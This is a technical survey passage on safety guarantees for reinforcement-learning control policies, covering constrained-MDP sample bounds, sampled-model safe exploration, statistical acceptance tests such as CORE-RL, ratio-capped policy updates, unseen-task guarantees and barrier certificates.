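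Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025), in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, find that $m$ constraints multiply the relaxed bound by $m$ and the strict bound by $m^3$, which is 125 for five constraints. The cubic growth may come from the proof rather than the problem, because an earlier strict bound they cite grows only in proportion to $m$. The earlier bound has an extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, so at $\gamma=0.99$ it is smaller only when there are more than ten constraints.

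| Setting | Relaxed | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| One discounted cost | $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ | $SA/((1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ |
| Long-run average cost | $SA(B+h)/\varepsilon^2$ | $SA(B+h)/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ |
| Linear in $k$ features | $k^2/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ | $k^2/((1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ |
| $m$ discounted costs | $mSA/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ | $m^3SA/((1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ |

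The factor $1/\zeta^2$ appears in every strict bound and in none of the relaxed ones. For average costs, $\zeta$ is measured per step. The 10 units per 100-step episode in the earlier example therefore become 0.1 units per step, and $1/\zeta^2$ is again 100.

### Safe exploration with sampled models

A robot that learns in the real world has to be safe during training as well as afterwards. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, ICML 2026) proves a guarantee of safety both during and after training for continuous states and actions. The paper assumes that the next state is $f^*(x,a)$ plus random noise, where $x$ is the current state, $a$ is the action and $f^*$ is an unknown function. Its method, SBSRL, starts with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, centered on a prior guess at $f^*$.

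SBSRL draws $M$ functions from this distribution, each a complete model of how the robot might move. Before every episode, SBSRL looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward whose expected cost is at most $d-\Delta$ in *all* $M$ models. As data arrive, it clips each model to the range that the data still allow. This can make policies available that were ruled out only because their expected cost was too high in an implausible model.

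The safety proof needs just one of the models to be close to the truth. Suppose that one of them differs from $f^*$ by at most $\nu$ in each of the $n$ state coordinates, for every state and action. Nobody has to know which model it is, because the policy meets the stricter limit in all of them. Its true cost can exceed its cost in the close model by at most

$$\Delta=\frac{\nu\sqrt n\,H^2c_{\max}}{\sigma_w},$$

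where $c_{\max}$ is the largest cost per step and $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Using this as the margin keeps the true expected cost within $d$. The factor $H^2$ has the same origin as $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ in CPO's bound.

By the theorem, with probability at least $1-2\alpha$, every policy that SBSRL runs has expected cost at most $d$. All episodes are safe if one of the original models is close to the truth and the ranges used for clipping always contain $f^*$. Because these same two events cover every episode, the permitted failure probability doesn't have to be divided among them.

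This proof relies on three assumptions:

- The noise is Gaussian and independent from step to step.
- The true dynamics differ from the prior guess by a function whose size and roughness, measured by a single norm, stay below a known bound $B$.
- At least one policy is safe, with room to spare, under every model that the prior allows.

The last assumption is stronger than assuming a positive Slater constant, since the same policy must be safe in all the models. Without something like it, the robot couldn't safely run its first episode.

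The required number of models can be enormous. For small success probabilities, it is approximately

$$M\approx\ln(1/\alpha)\,e^{\,n(B^2/2+\phi(\nu))},$$

where $\phi(\nu)$ grows as the required closeness $\nu$ shrinks. With three state coordinates, $B=3$ and 95% confidence that a close model exists, $M$ exceeds two million even if $\phi(\nu)$ is zero. It won't be zero. For episodes of 100 steps with costs up to 1 and a noise level of 0.01, a margin of 1 requires $\nu$ to be about $6\times10^{-7}$. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that their bound on $M$ can be large and report that far fewer models were enough in practice.

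SBSRL also requires each policy to visit states and actions where the model is uncertain enough, because a robot that only repeats familiar behavior would be safe but learn little. Once no safe policy can meet this requirement, SBSRL stops exploring and returns the policy with the highest predicted reward. Under further smoothness assumptions, Vignola and colleagues prove that exploration ends after a finite number of episodes and that the returned policy is nearly optimal among those SBSRL could reach safely. If a robot has two safe gaits but falls with every gait in between, SBSRL may find only one of them.

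### The experiments with SBSRL

Vignola and colleagues first tested SBSRL with Gaussian processes on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, using 30 models and five random seeds. SBSRL stayed within the cost limit throughout training, while a version that checked only the average model exceeded it in both tasks. The main experiments drew a new random prediction at every step, which the theorem doesn't cover. In a separate comparison, the theorem's sampling method also produced no observed violations, although the theorem probably requires far more than 30 models.

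The next experiment used a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a stack of tires. The controller ran 60 times per second and received 45 numbers, including past measurements to compensate for delays. Gaussian processes would have been too slow, so five neural networks replaced the sampled models. Before learning online, the networks trained on 25,000 transitions from a safe but mediocre policy, about seven minutes of driving.

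The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, with a limit that allowed light contact. Over 75 episodes, SBSRL improved on the original policy's reward and kept its average cost within the limit. A version that used the networks' average cost prediction had higher costs during training. These results are encouraging evidence for checking each model separately, but they come from three seeds on one task. Vignola and colleagues state that the neural version "does not inherit the GP theorems".

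### Neural networks and the choice of margin

The bounds for finite CMDPs are no use for a task like AntCircle, because even if each of the 113 numbers in the robot's state could take only two values, there would be about $10^{34}$ states. The linear bounds don't depend on the number of states, but they require known features, and a neural network learns its features during training. Both kinds of proof also require a nearly optimal solution to each estimated problem, which gradient descent on a network doesn't guarantee. The mixing argument still applies, since an agent can choose randomly between two networks at the start of an episode.

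SBSRL's safety theorem allows the policy to be a neural network. But the theorem doesn't apply to the race car, because nothing guarantees that at least one of the five networks modeling the dynamics is close to the true dynamics everywhere. The smoothness assumption is also doubtful, because the car's speed changes almost instantly when it hits a tire.

The theorems are still useful for choosing a safety margin. Unlike CPO's cost shaping, they tie the margin to the error in the estimated cost, so the margin should shrink as data accumulate. Halving it should take four times as many episodes.

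A designer should also estimate $\zeta$ before choosing a margin, for instance by training one policy to minimize cost alone. Liu, Yang and Vaswani prove a result for any solver with a known error, in which the margin is four times the error and the error must be at most $\zeta/6$. Suppose the limit is 25 and the safest policy has a cost of 19, so $\zeta$ is 6. Then the error must be at most 1. With an error of 5, the margin would be 20 and the stricter limit would be 5, which no policy can meet. The designer would have to reduce the error, find a safer policy or accept a higher limit.

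A margin may sacrifice far less reward than in the proof's worst case, where switching to the safest policy loses all $H$ units. If the designer knows that the safest policy earns at most 20 less than the best one, the margin in the earlier example can be 1.25 instead of 0.25. By the same formula, the strict guarantee then takes about $1.6\times10^9$ episodes instead of $4\times10^{10}$.

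## From test episodes to a certificate for deployment

Network operators buy control policies from several vendors, for instance to set the tilt of antennas, and a vendor may deliver its policy as a sealed program to protect its intellectual property. *CORE-RL* is a test procedure for this situation. The operator can send the policy observations and receive actions, but can't inspect its network or find out what reward it was trained on. An acceptance test needs no more than that:

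1. Define what counts as a failed episode.
2. Fix the highest acceptable failure rate, the confidence level and the number of episodes.
3. Freeze the policy.
4. Run the episodes independently, each from a new random starting state.
5. Count the failures and compute the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the failure rate.
6. Accept the policy if the bound is within the acceptable rate, and otherwise reject it.

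*CORE-RL* sets the acceptable failure rate at 5% and the confidence level at 90%. A policy can then pass with 45 episodes and no failures, but such a short test rejects many good policies. A policy that fails in 3% of episodes has only a 25% chance of passing. The same policy passes a test of 306 episodes, which allows 10 failures, about 70% of the time. With 1,202 episodes and 50 permitted failures, it passes 99% of the time.

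*CORE-RL* also suggests saving effort by adding episodes only when early results show that certification is still possible. But the Clopper–Pearson bound holds only for a test length chosen in advance. If an engineer extends an unsuccessful test of 45 episodes to 77, then 105, then 132, a policy that fails in 5% of episodes passes 20% of the time instead of 10%. The paper's experiments avoid this problem because they use 10,000 episodes in every condition.

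### What CORE-RL accepted and rejected

In *CORE-RL*, an episode fails if the robot doesn't complete its task or if its total cost exceeds a budget of 100. Counting only the cost can make a useless policy look safe. One policy for a four-legged robot with a speed limit exceeded the budget in 99.8% of episodes. With random noise added to the robot's sensors, the policy never exceeded the budget, but it failed the task in 94% of episodes. The robot probably fell before it could go fast enough to incur much cost.

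The experiments covered 12 policies, one for each pairing of four algorithms with three tasks. The six policies trained without a cost limit all failed the noise-free test, with failure rates from 11% to 99.9%. The other six came from PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian.

| Task | Algorithm | Task not completed | Cost over budget | Either | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with speed limit | PPO-Lagrangian | 1.6% | 79.7% | 80.9% | 81.8% | Rejected |
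| Ant with speed limit | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.0% | Accepted |
| CarGoal | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.1% | 3.7% | 13.7% | 14.5% | Rejected |
| CarGoal | TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 5.1% | Rejected |
| PointGoal | PPO-Lagrangian | 5.8% | 2.0% | 7.8% | 8.4% | Rejected |
| PointGoal | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 3.3% | Accepted |

The two accepted policies almost certainly violate the constraint they were trained on, which limits expected cost to 25. Over 10,000 noise-free episodes, their average costs were 29.7 for the ant and 29.3 for PointGoal. They passed because the test instead limits how often an episode's cost exceeds 100.

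The result also depends heavily on the budget. *CORE-RL* recalculated the bounds for other budgets and averaged them over nine settings with small disturbances. With a budget of 25, the average bound was 80% for the accepted ant policy and 48% for the accepted PointGoal policy. With a budget of 250, it was 2.3% for the rejected CarGoal policy. An operator therefore has to choose the budget before seeing any results, based on the harm that a given cost represents.

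### Testing many conditions at once

*CORE-RL* repeats the test with disturbances. One grid combines three levels of random sensor noise with three levels of noise in the robot's actions. For CarGoal, the paper also changes the car's mass and friction, delays its actions and rearranges the obstacles. The settings in which a policy passes form its operational design domain, the conditions under which the operator has evidence that the policy is reliable.

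Testing many settings creates the same problem as testing many candidate policies. If a policy's true failure rate is just above 5% in all nine cells of a grid, and every cell is tested at 90% confidence, the policy has a 61% chance of passing in at least one. *CORE-RL* corrects for this with the union bound, dividing the permitted error of 10% among the cells, so each cell has a 1.1% chance of passing wrongly.

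With 10,000 episodes per cell, the correction only raises the margin from about 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. But it changed the result for the TRPO-Lagrangian policy in CarGoal, which failed in 460 of 10,000 noise-free episodes. The corrected bound is 5.1%, too high to pass, while the uncorrected bound of 4.9% would have passed. Both bounds are valid, but the uncorrected one supports a claim about the noise-free condition alone, while the corrected one supports a claim about the whole grid. The operator has to decide before the test which claim to make.

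The correction covers only one kind of disturbance and one policy at a time. The CarGoal policies were tested under seven kinds, with 75 settings in total. An operator who combines all seven sets of results for a policy has up to a 70% chance of including at least one wrong pass. Dividing the 10% among all 75 settings would limit that chance to 10% but raise the margin to about 0.65 percentage points. With that margin, TRPO-Lagrangian would keep all its passes in PointGoal but lose at least three in CarGoal. Choosing the best of several vendors' policies requires a further correction.

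A rejected policy isn't necessarily unsafe. The CarGoal policy's measured failure rate of 4.6% suggests that its true rate is below 5%, but it would have needed about 15,500 episodes for an even chance of passing. Its results near the threshold are also odd, because it failed the test without any delay but passed in seven of the nine settings with delayed actions. The paper's main text nevertheless describes it as unreliable under delay. Long delays reduced its reward by up to a fifth, so the car may have encountered fewer hazards because it was making less progress.

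Averaging over cells can also hide failures. In its summary of small disturbances, *CORE-RL* marks the TRPO-Lagrangian ant policy as passing because the average bound over nine cells is 3.2%, even though two of those cells have bounds above 5%.

### What the certificate leaves out

A certificate covers the tested conditions and random mixtures of them. If a policy fails in at most 5% of episodes in each of several settings, it also fails in at most 5% of episodes when the setting varies at random among them. But a pass at two noise levels doesn't guarantee a pass at a level in between, and failure rates can be much higher outside the tested conditions. The accepted PointGoal policy's failure rate rose from 2.9% to 39% with the smallest amount of Gaussian sensor noise. In CarGoal, a mild rearrangement of the obstacles raised TRPO-Lagrangian's failure rate from 4.6% to 19%.

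*CORE-RL* also includes disturbances that it calls adversarial, but they don't seem to be a worst case. At their highest level, they left the PointGoal policy's failure rate at 2.9%, while random noise at a similar nominal level raised it more than tenfold. Either the attack is weak or its scale isn't comparable to the noise's.

Episodes are much easier to keep independent in a simulator than elsewhere. Suppose a delivery robot fails on every trip in the rain and never otherwise, and one day in 20 is rainy, so its failure rate is 5%. An engineer who runs 10,000 trips on one dry day sees no failures and computes an upper bound of 0.02%. The bound is wrong because it treats the trips as independent, when they all shared the same day's weather. Even a correct bound on the failure rate doesn't limit how failures cluster in deployment, so a whole fleet of these robots could fail on the same day.

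The cost function may also omit a kind of harm. If a robot incurs a cost only for entering marked hazards, it incurs none for pushing a person aside. In *CORE-RL*, the operator defines the costs and goals for the test, which protects against a vendor who trained on the wrong ones, but not if the operator overlooks the same harm.

The certificate applies only to the frozen policy. If the vendor retrains that policy, the operator needs a new test or a bound on the effect of the change.

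### Carrying a bound to a modified policy

Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, derive such a bound. Their method starts from a tested base policy $\pi$ and limits how much more likely the new policy $\pi'$ can make any action:

$$\frac{\pi'(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)}\le\rho\quad\text{for every state and action}.$$

The probability of a trajectory changes by the product of these ratios, the same product as in the importance weights of off-policy evaluation. Over $T$ steps, no trajectory can therefore become more than $\rho^T$ times as likely. Adding up all the trajectories that fail gives

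$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi'}(\text{failure})=\sum_{\tau\text{ fails}}p_{\pi'}(\tau)\le\rho^T\sum_{\tau\text{ fails}}p_{\pi}(\tau)=\rho^T\,\mathbb{P}_{\pi}(\text{failure}).$$

With $\rho=1.01$ and 100 steps, the factor is 2.7. If a test has shown that the base policy fails in at most 1% of episodes, the new policy fails in at most 2.7%. This bound doesn't require running the new policy. It holds for every policy within the cap at once, so an optimizer can search among them without a union bound.

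The bound is usually loose because it assumes the largest increase at every step. Suppose a single action causes the failure, and the base policy takes it with probability 0.0001 at each step. Making that action 1% more likely raises the failure rate over 100 steps by about 1%, from 0.995% to 1.005%. The full factor of 2.7 applies to a failure that requires 100 consecutive actions, each 1% more likely. Without knowledge of how failures happen, the bound has to cover both cases.

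Cloete and colleagues test the base policy with the scenario approach. This method from control theory finds a solution that satisfies randomly sampled conditions, then bounds the chance that the solution violates a new one. For a fixed policy, the formula is the same as Clopper and Pearson's.

To enforce the cap, the method replaces the new policy's action distribution at each step with the closest permitted one. Both policies draw actions from normal distributions, so the cap leaves the new policy little room to differ from the base policy. The ratio of two normal densities with the same standard deviation but different means has no upper limit, so the new policy can shift its mean only if its distribution is narrower than the base policy's. With a single action dimension, a cap of 1.12 lets the mean action move by at most about 0.11 of the base policy's standard deviation, and a cap of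 1.01 allows about 0.01.

The experiment used a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without touching a hazard. Cloete and colleagues made each action last ten times as long as usual and cut episodes off at 21 steps, because the bound grows exponentially with the number of steps. From about 10,000 test episodes, they concluded that the base policy's failure rate was below 0.9%, with an error probability of one in ten million. They then changed the policy to reach the goal faster.

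| Cap on the ratio, $\rho$ | Guaranteed failure rate | Average steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (base policy) | 0.9% | 14.0 |
| 1.12 | 10% | 13.7 |
| 100 | None | 12.0 |

The last row is for a policy trained with the cap in place. At a cap of 1.12, the route is 2.1% shorter, but the guarantee allows about 11 times as many failures. This reduction in route length is about a seventh of the improvement available at a cap of 100. The guarantee disappears at a cap of around 1.25.

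Direct tests gave far more favorable results. From 1,000 episodes of each new policy, Cloete and colleagues computed upper bounds of about 2.5%, even at a cap of 100. The policies may be even safer than that, since 1,000 episodes without a failure can't give a bound below 1.6% at the confidence level of the base test. But much of this safety came from the way the policies were trained. When the researchers applied a cap of 100 to a policy trained without regard to the hazard, violations rose substantially.

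The advance guarantee is therefore most useful for deciding whether a new policy is safe enough to try. For the 1,000-step episodes in the running example, keeping the increase below a factor of ten requires a cap of 1.0023, which permits almost no change.

The theorem also allows the environment to change, as long as no transition's probability grows by more than a fixed factor. This condition is hard to meet in a nearly deterministic simulator, because a small change in friction can lead to next states that previously had zero probability, and no finite factor bounds that increase.

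### New tasks from the same source

Another way to handle a changing environment is to sample many environments and treat each one as a task. Schnitzer and colleagues' guarantee combines uncertainty about the policy's performance within each task with uncertainty about unsampled tasks.

A simple version of the argument uses two bounds from earlier sections. Suppose an operator samples 250 warehouses at random and runs a robot's policy for 1,000 episodes in each. The operator then computes a lower bound on the success rate in each warehouse, with an error probability of 0.00002 per bound. The chance that at least one of the 250 bounds is wrong is at most 0.5%.

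Suppose all 250 bounds are at least 95%. Then all 250 warehouses meet the 95% standard, unless one of the bounds is wrong. The rule for tests without failures implies that at most 2.1% of all warehouses fall short, with another 0.5% chance of error. The operator can therefore claim with 99% confidence that the robot would succeed at least 95% of the time in at least 97.9% of new warehouses.

Schnitzer and colleagues' theorem holds even if a few bounds are wrong, instead of requiring all to be right. It allows for any number of wrong bounds by dividing part of the permitted error among 251 cases. With the error probability of 0.0001 per task from their experiments, their formula gives 94.1% in this example. The simple version seems tighter, although its smaller error probability per task makes Hoeffding margins about 8% wider.

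The experiments tested the theorem on a grid with two slippery bridges, two simulated walking robots with varying mass and size, and a navigation robot that follows instructions written in a formal language. In each environment, the guarantees were correct when checked against 10 million trajectories. They were also close to the measured values, especially for performance levels that nearly all tasks reached.

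The guarantee concerns average performance within a new task, which suits a robot that will work in one warehouse for years. An operator who wants a guarantee about the next single episode in a new warehouse can use only one episode per sampled warehouse. If all 250 of those episodes are free of failures, the failure rate is at most 1.8% at 99% confidence. The full set of 250,000 episodes comes from only 250 warehouses, so treating the episodes as independent would wrongly suggest a bound of 0.002% if none failed.

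Both guarantees require the new warehouse to come from the same distribution as the sampled ones. If the operator sampled only warehouses with smooth floors, neither guarantee applies to a warehouse with a rough floor. Schnitzer and colleagues leave such shifts, including the move from simulation to a real robot, to future work.

### Barrier certificates, proved and sampled

The methods described so far certify a rate of failure. A barrier certificate also identifies states from which the system is safe. It is a function of the state, nonnegative in a safe region and negative wherever the system is unsafe. If no transition can take the function from a nonnegative value to a negative one, a system that starts in the safe region never leaves it.

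Consider a car approaching a stopped truck. Let $x$ be the distance, $v$ the speed and $b$ the deceleration under full braking. The function

$$B=x-\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. During full braking, $x$ and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so $B$ stays constant. A policy that brakes fully before $B$ can become negative will never hit the truck. This proof covers every speed and distance without a single test drive, but it depends on $b$. At 20 meters per second and a distance of 50 meters, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² has 25 meters to spare. If ice reduces the braking to 3 m/s², the car needs 67 meters and hits the truck.

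When the dynamics are unknown, the certificate has to come from sampled trajectories. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) proposes a method that compresses camera images into a short list of numbers and looks for a linear function of them that separates safe from unsafe behavior. It constructs two such functions, one by expanding a small region to include safe trajectories and the other by shrinking a large region to exclude unsafe ones. Together, they give a lower and an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

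The scenario approach also accounts for fitting these functions to the data. Each fitted parameter beyond the first counts like one more observed violation. With $k$ violations, $q$ parameters, $m=k+q-1$ and error probability $\alpha$, the paper gives the bound as

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(m+\sqrt{2m\ln(1/\alpha)}\Big).$$

This seems slightly too low when $m$ is small. For $m=1$ and 95% confidence, it gives $3.4/N$, while the exact binomial calculation gives $4.7/N$.

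The second phase of training concentrates on the states between the two regions, whose safety is least certain. For a simulated ant, this narrowed the range for the violation probability from 11–41% to 9–18%, while the normalized reward rose from 0.62 to 0.94. Ordinary PPO ended with a range of 20–45%. For balancing a pole on a cart, the range narrowed from 21–48% to 10–15%. These results suggest that the certificates are useful for choosing training scenarios. They are weak evidence for deployment, however, because the final upper bounds are at least three times the 5% that *CORE-RL* accepts.

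A sampled barrier certificate is also weaker than the car's. It bounds the probability of a violation for trajectories like the sampled ones, but it doesn't prove that every transition stays in the safe region. A longer version, *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026), points out that certainty would require checking every possible trajectory. The scenario approach also needs many independent trajectories, which *Data-Driven Stochastic Control* (2025) notes can be hard or impossible to collect.

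### Comparison with formal verification

Formal verification proves that a system can't violate a requirement, as the braking argument does for the car. For a learned policy, such a proof usually requires the network's parameters and a model of the environment. The methods in this section replace some of that knowledge with samples.

| Method | What someone has to know or have | What it can conclude |
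|---|---|---|
| Acceptance test (*CORE-RL*) | A way to run the policy in the chosen conditions | The failure rate is below a limit in those conditions |
| Ratio cap (Cloete and colleagues) | A tested policy and the action probabilities of both policies | The new policy's failure rate is below a limit before anyone runs it |
| Unseen tasks (Schnitzer and colleagues) | Randomly sampled tasks and episodes in each | A stated share of new tasks meets a performance standard |
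| Sampled barrier (Prashant and Easwaran) | Trajectories labeled safe or unsafe | The violation probability is within a range, with an estimate of the safe region |
| Formal verification | The policy's internals and a model of the dynamics | No violation occurs from any allowed starting state, if the model is right |

The first four conclusions hold at a stated confidence and allow some failures. Formal verification can rule out all failures, including those too rare to find by testing, but it relies on a model that may be unavailable or wrong. Prashant and Easwaran add that the classical methods struggle to scale to complex environments. According to *CORE-RL*, proving that a sealed neural policy has no errors is computationally intractable.

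Some methods combine a partial model with samples. An earlier approach by Schnitzer and coauthors assumes a finite number of states and known possible transitions, then estimates a range for each transition's probability from data. It must divide the permitted error among all the transitions, so its guarantees loosen as the environment grows. In a comparison on two grids, the newer guarantees were tighter for the same data, and more so on the bigger grid. However, the older method can handle performance measures that get worse as an episode continues. The newer one needs an adjustment for these when episodes have no end.

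Engineers can also keep checking a certificate after deployment. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) is about barrier functions that look sound on the training data but fail elsewhere. Its monitor checks the barrier condition against the running system's behavior and raises an alarm when the evidence against the condition is strong enough. Like the confidence sequences described earlier, it limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the system runs. That limit doesn't apply to missed failures, so the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the certificate still holds.
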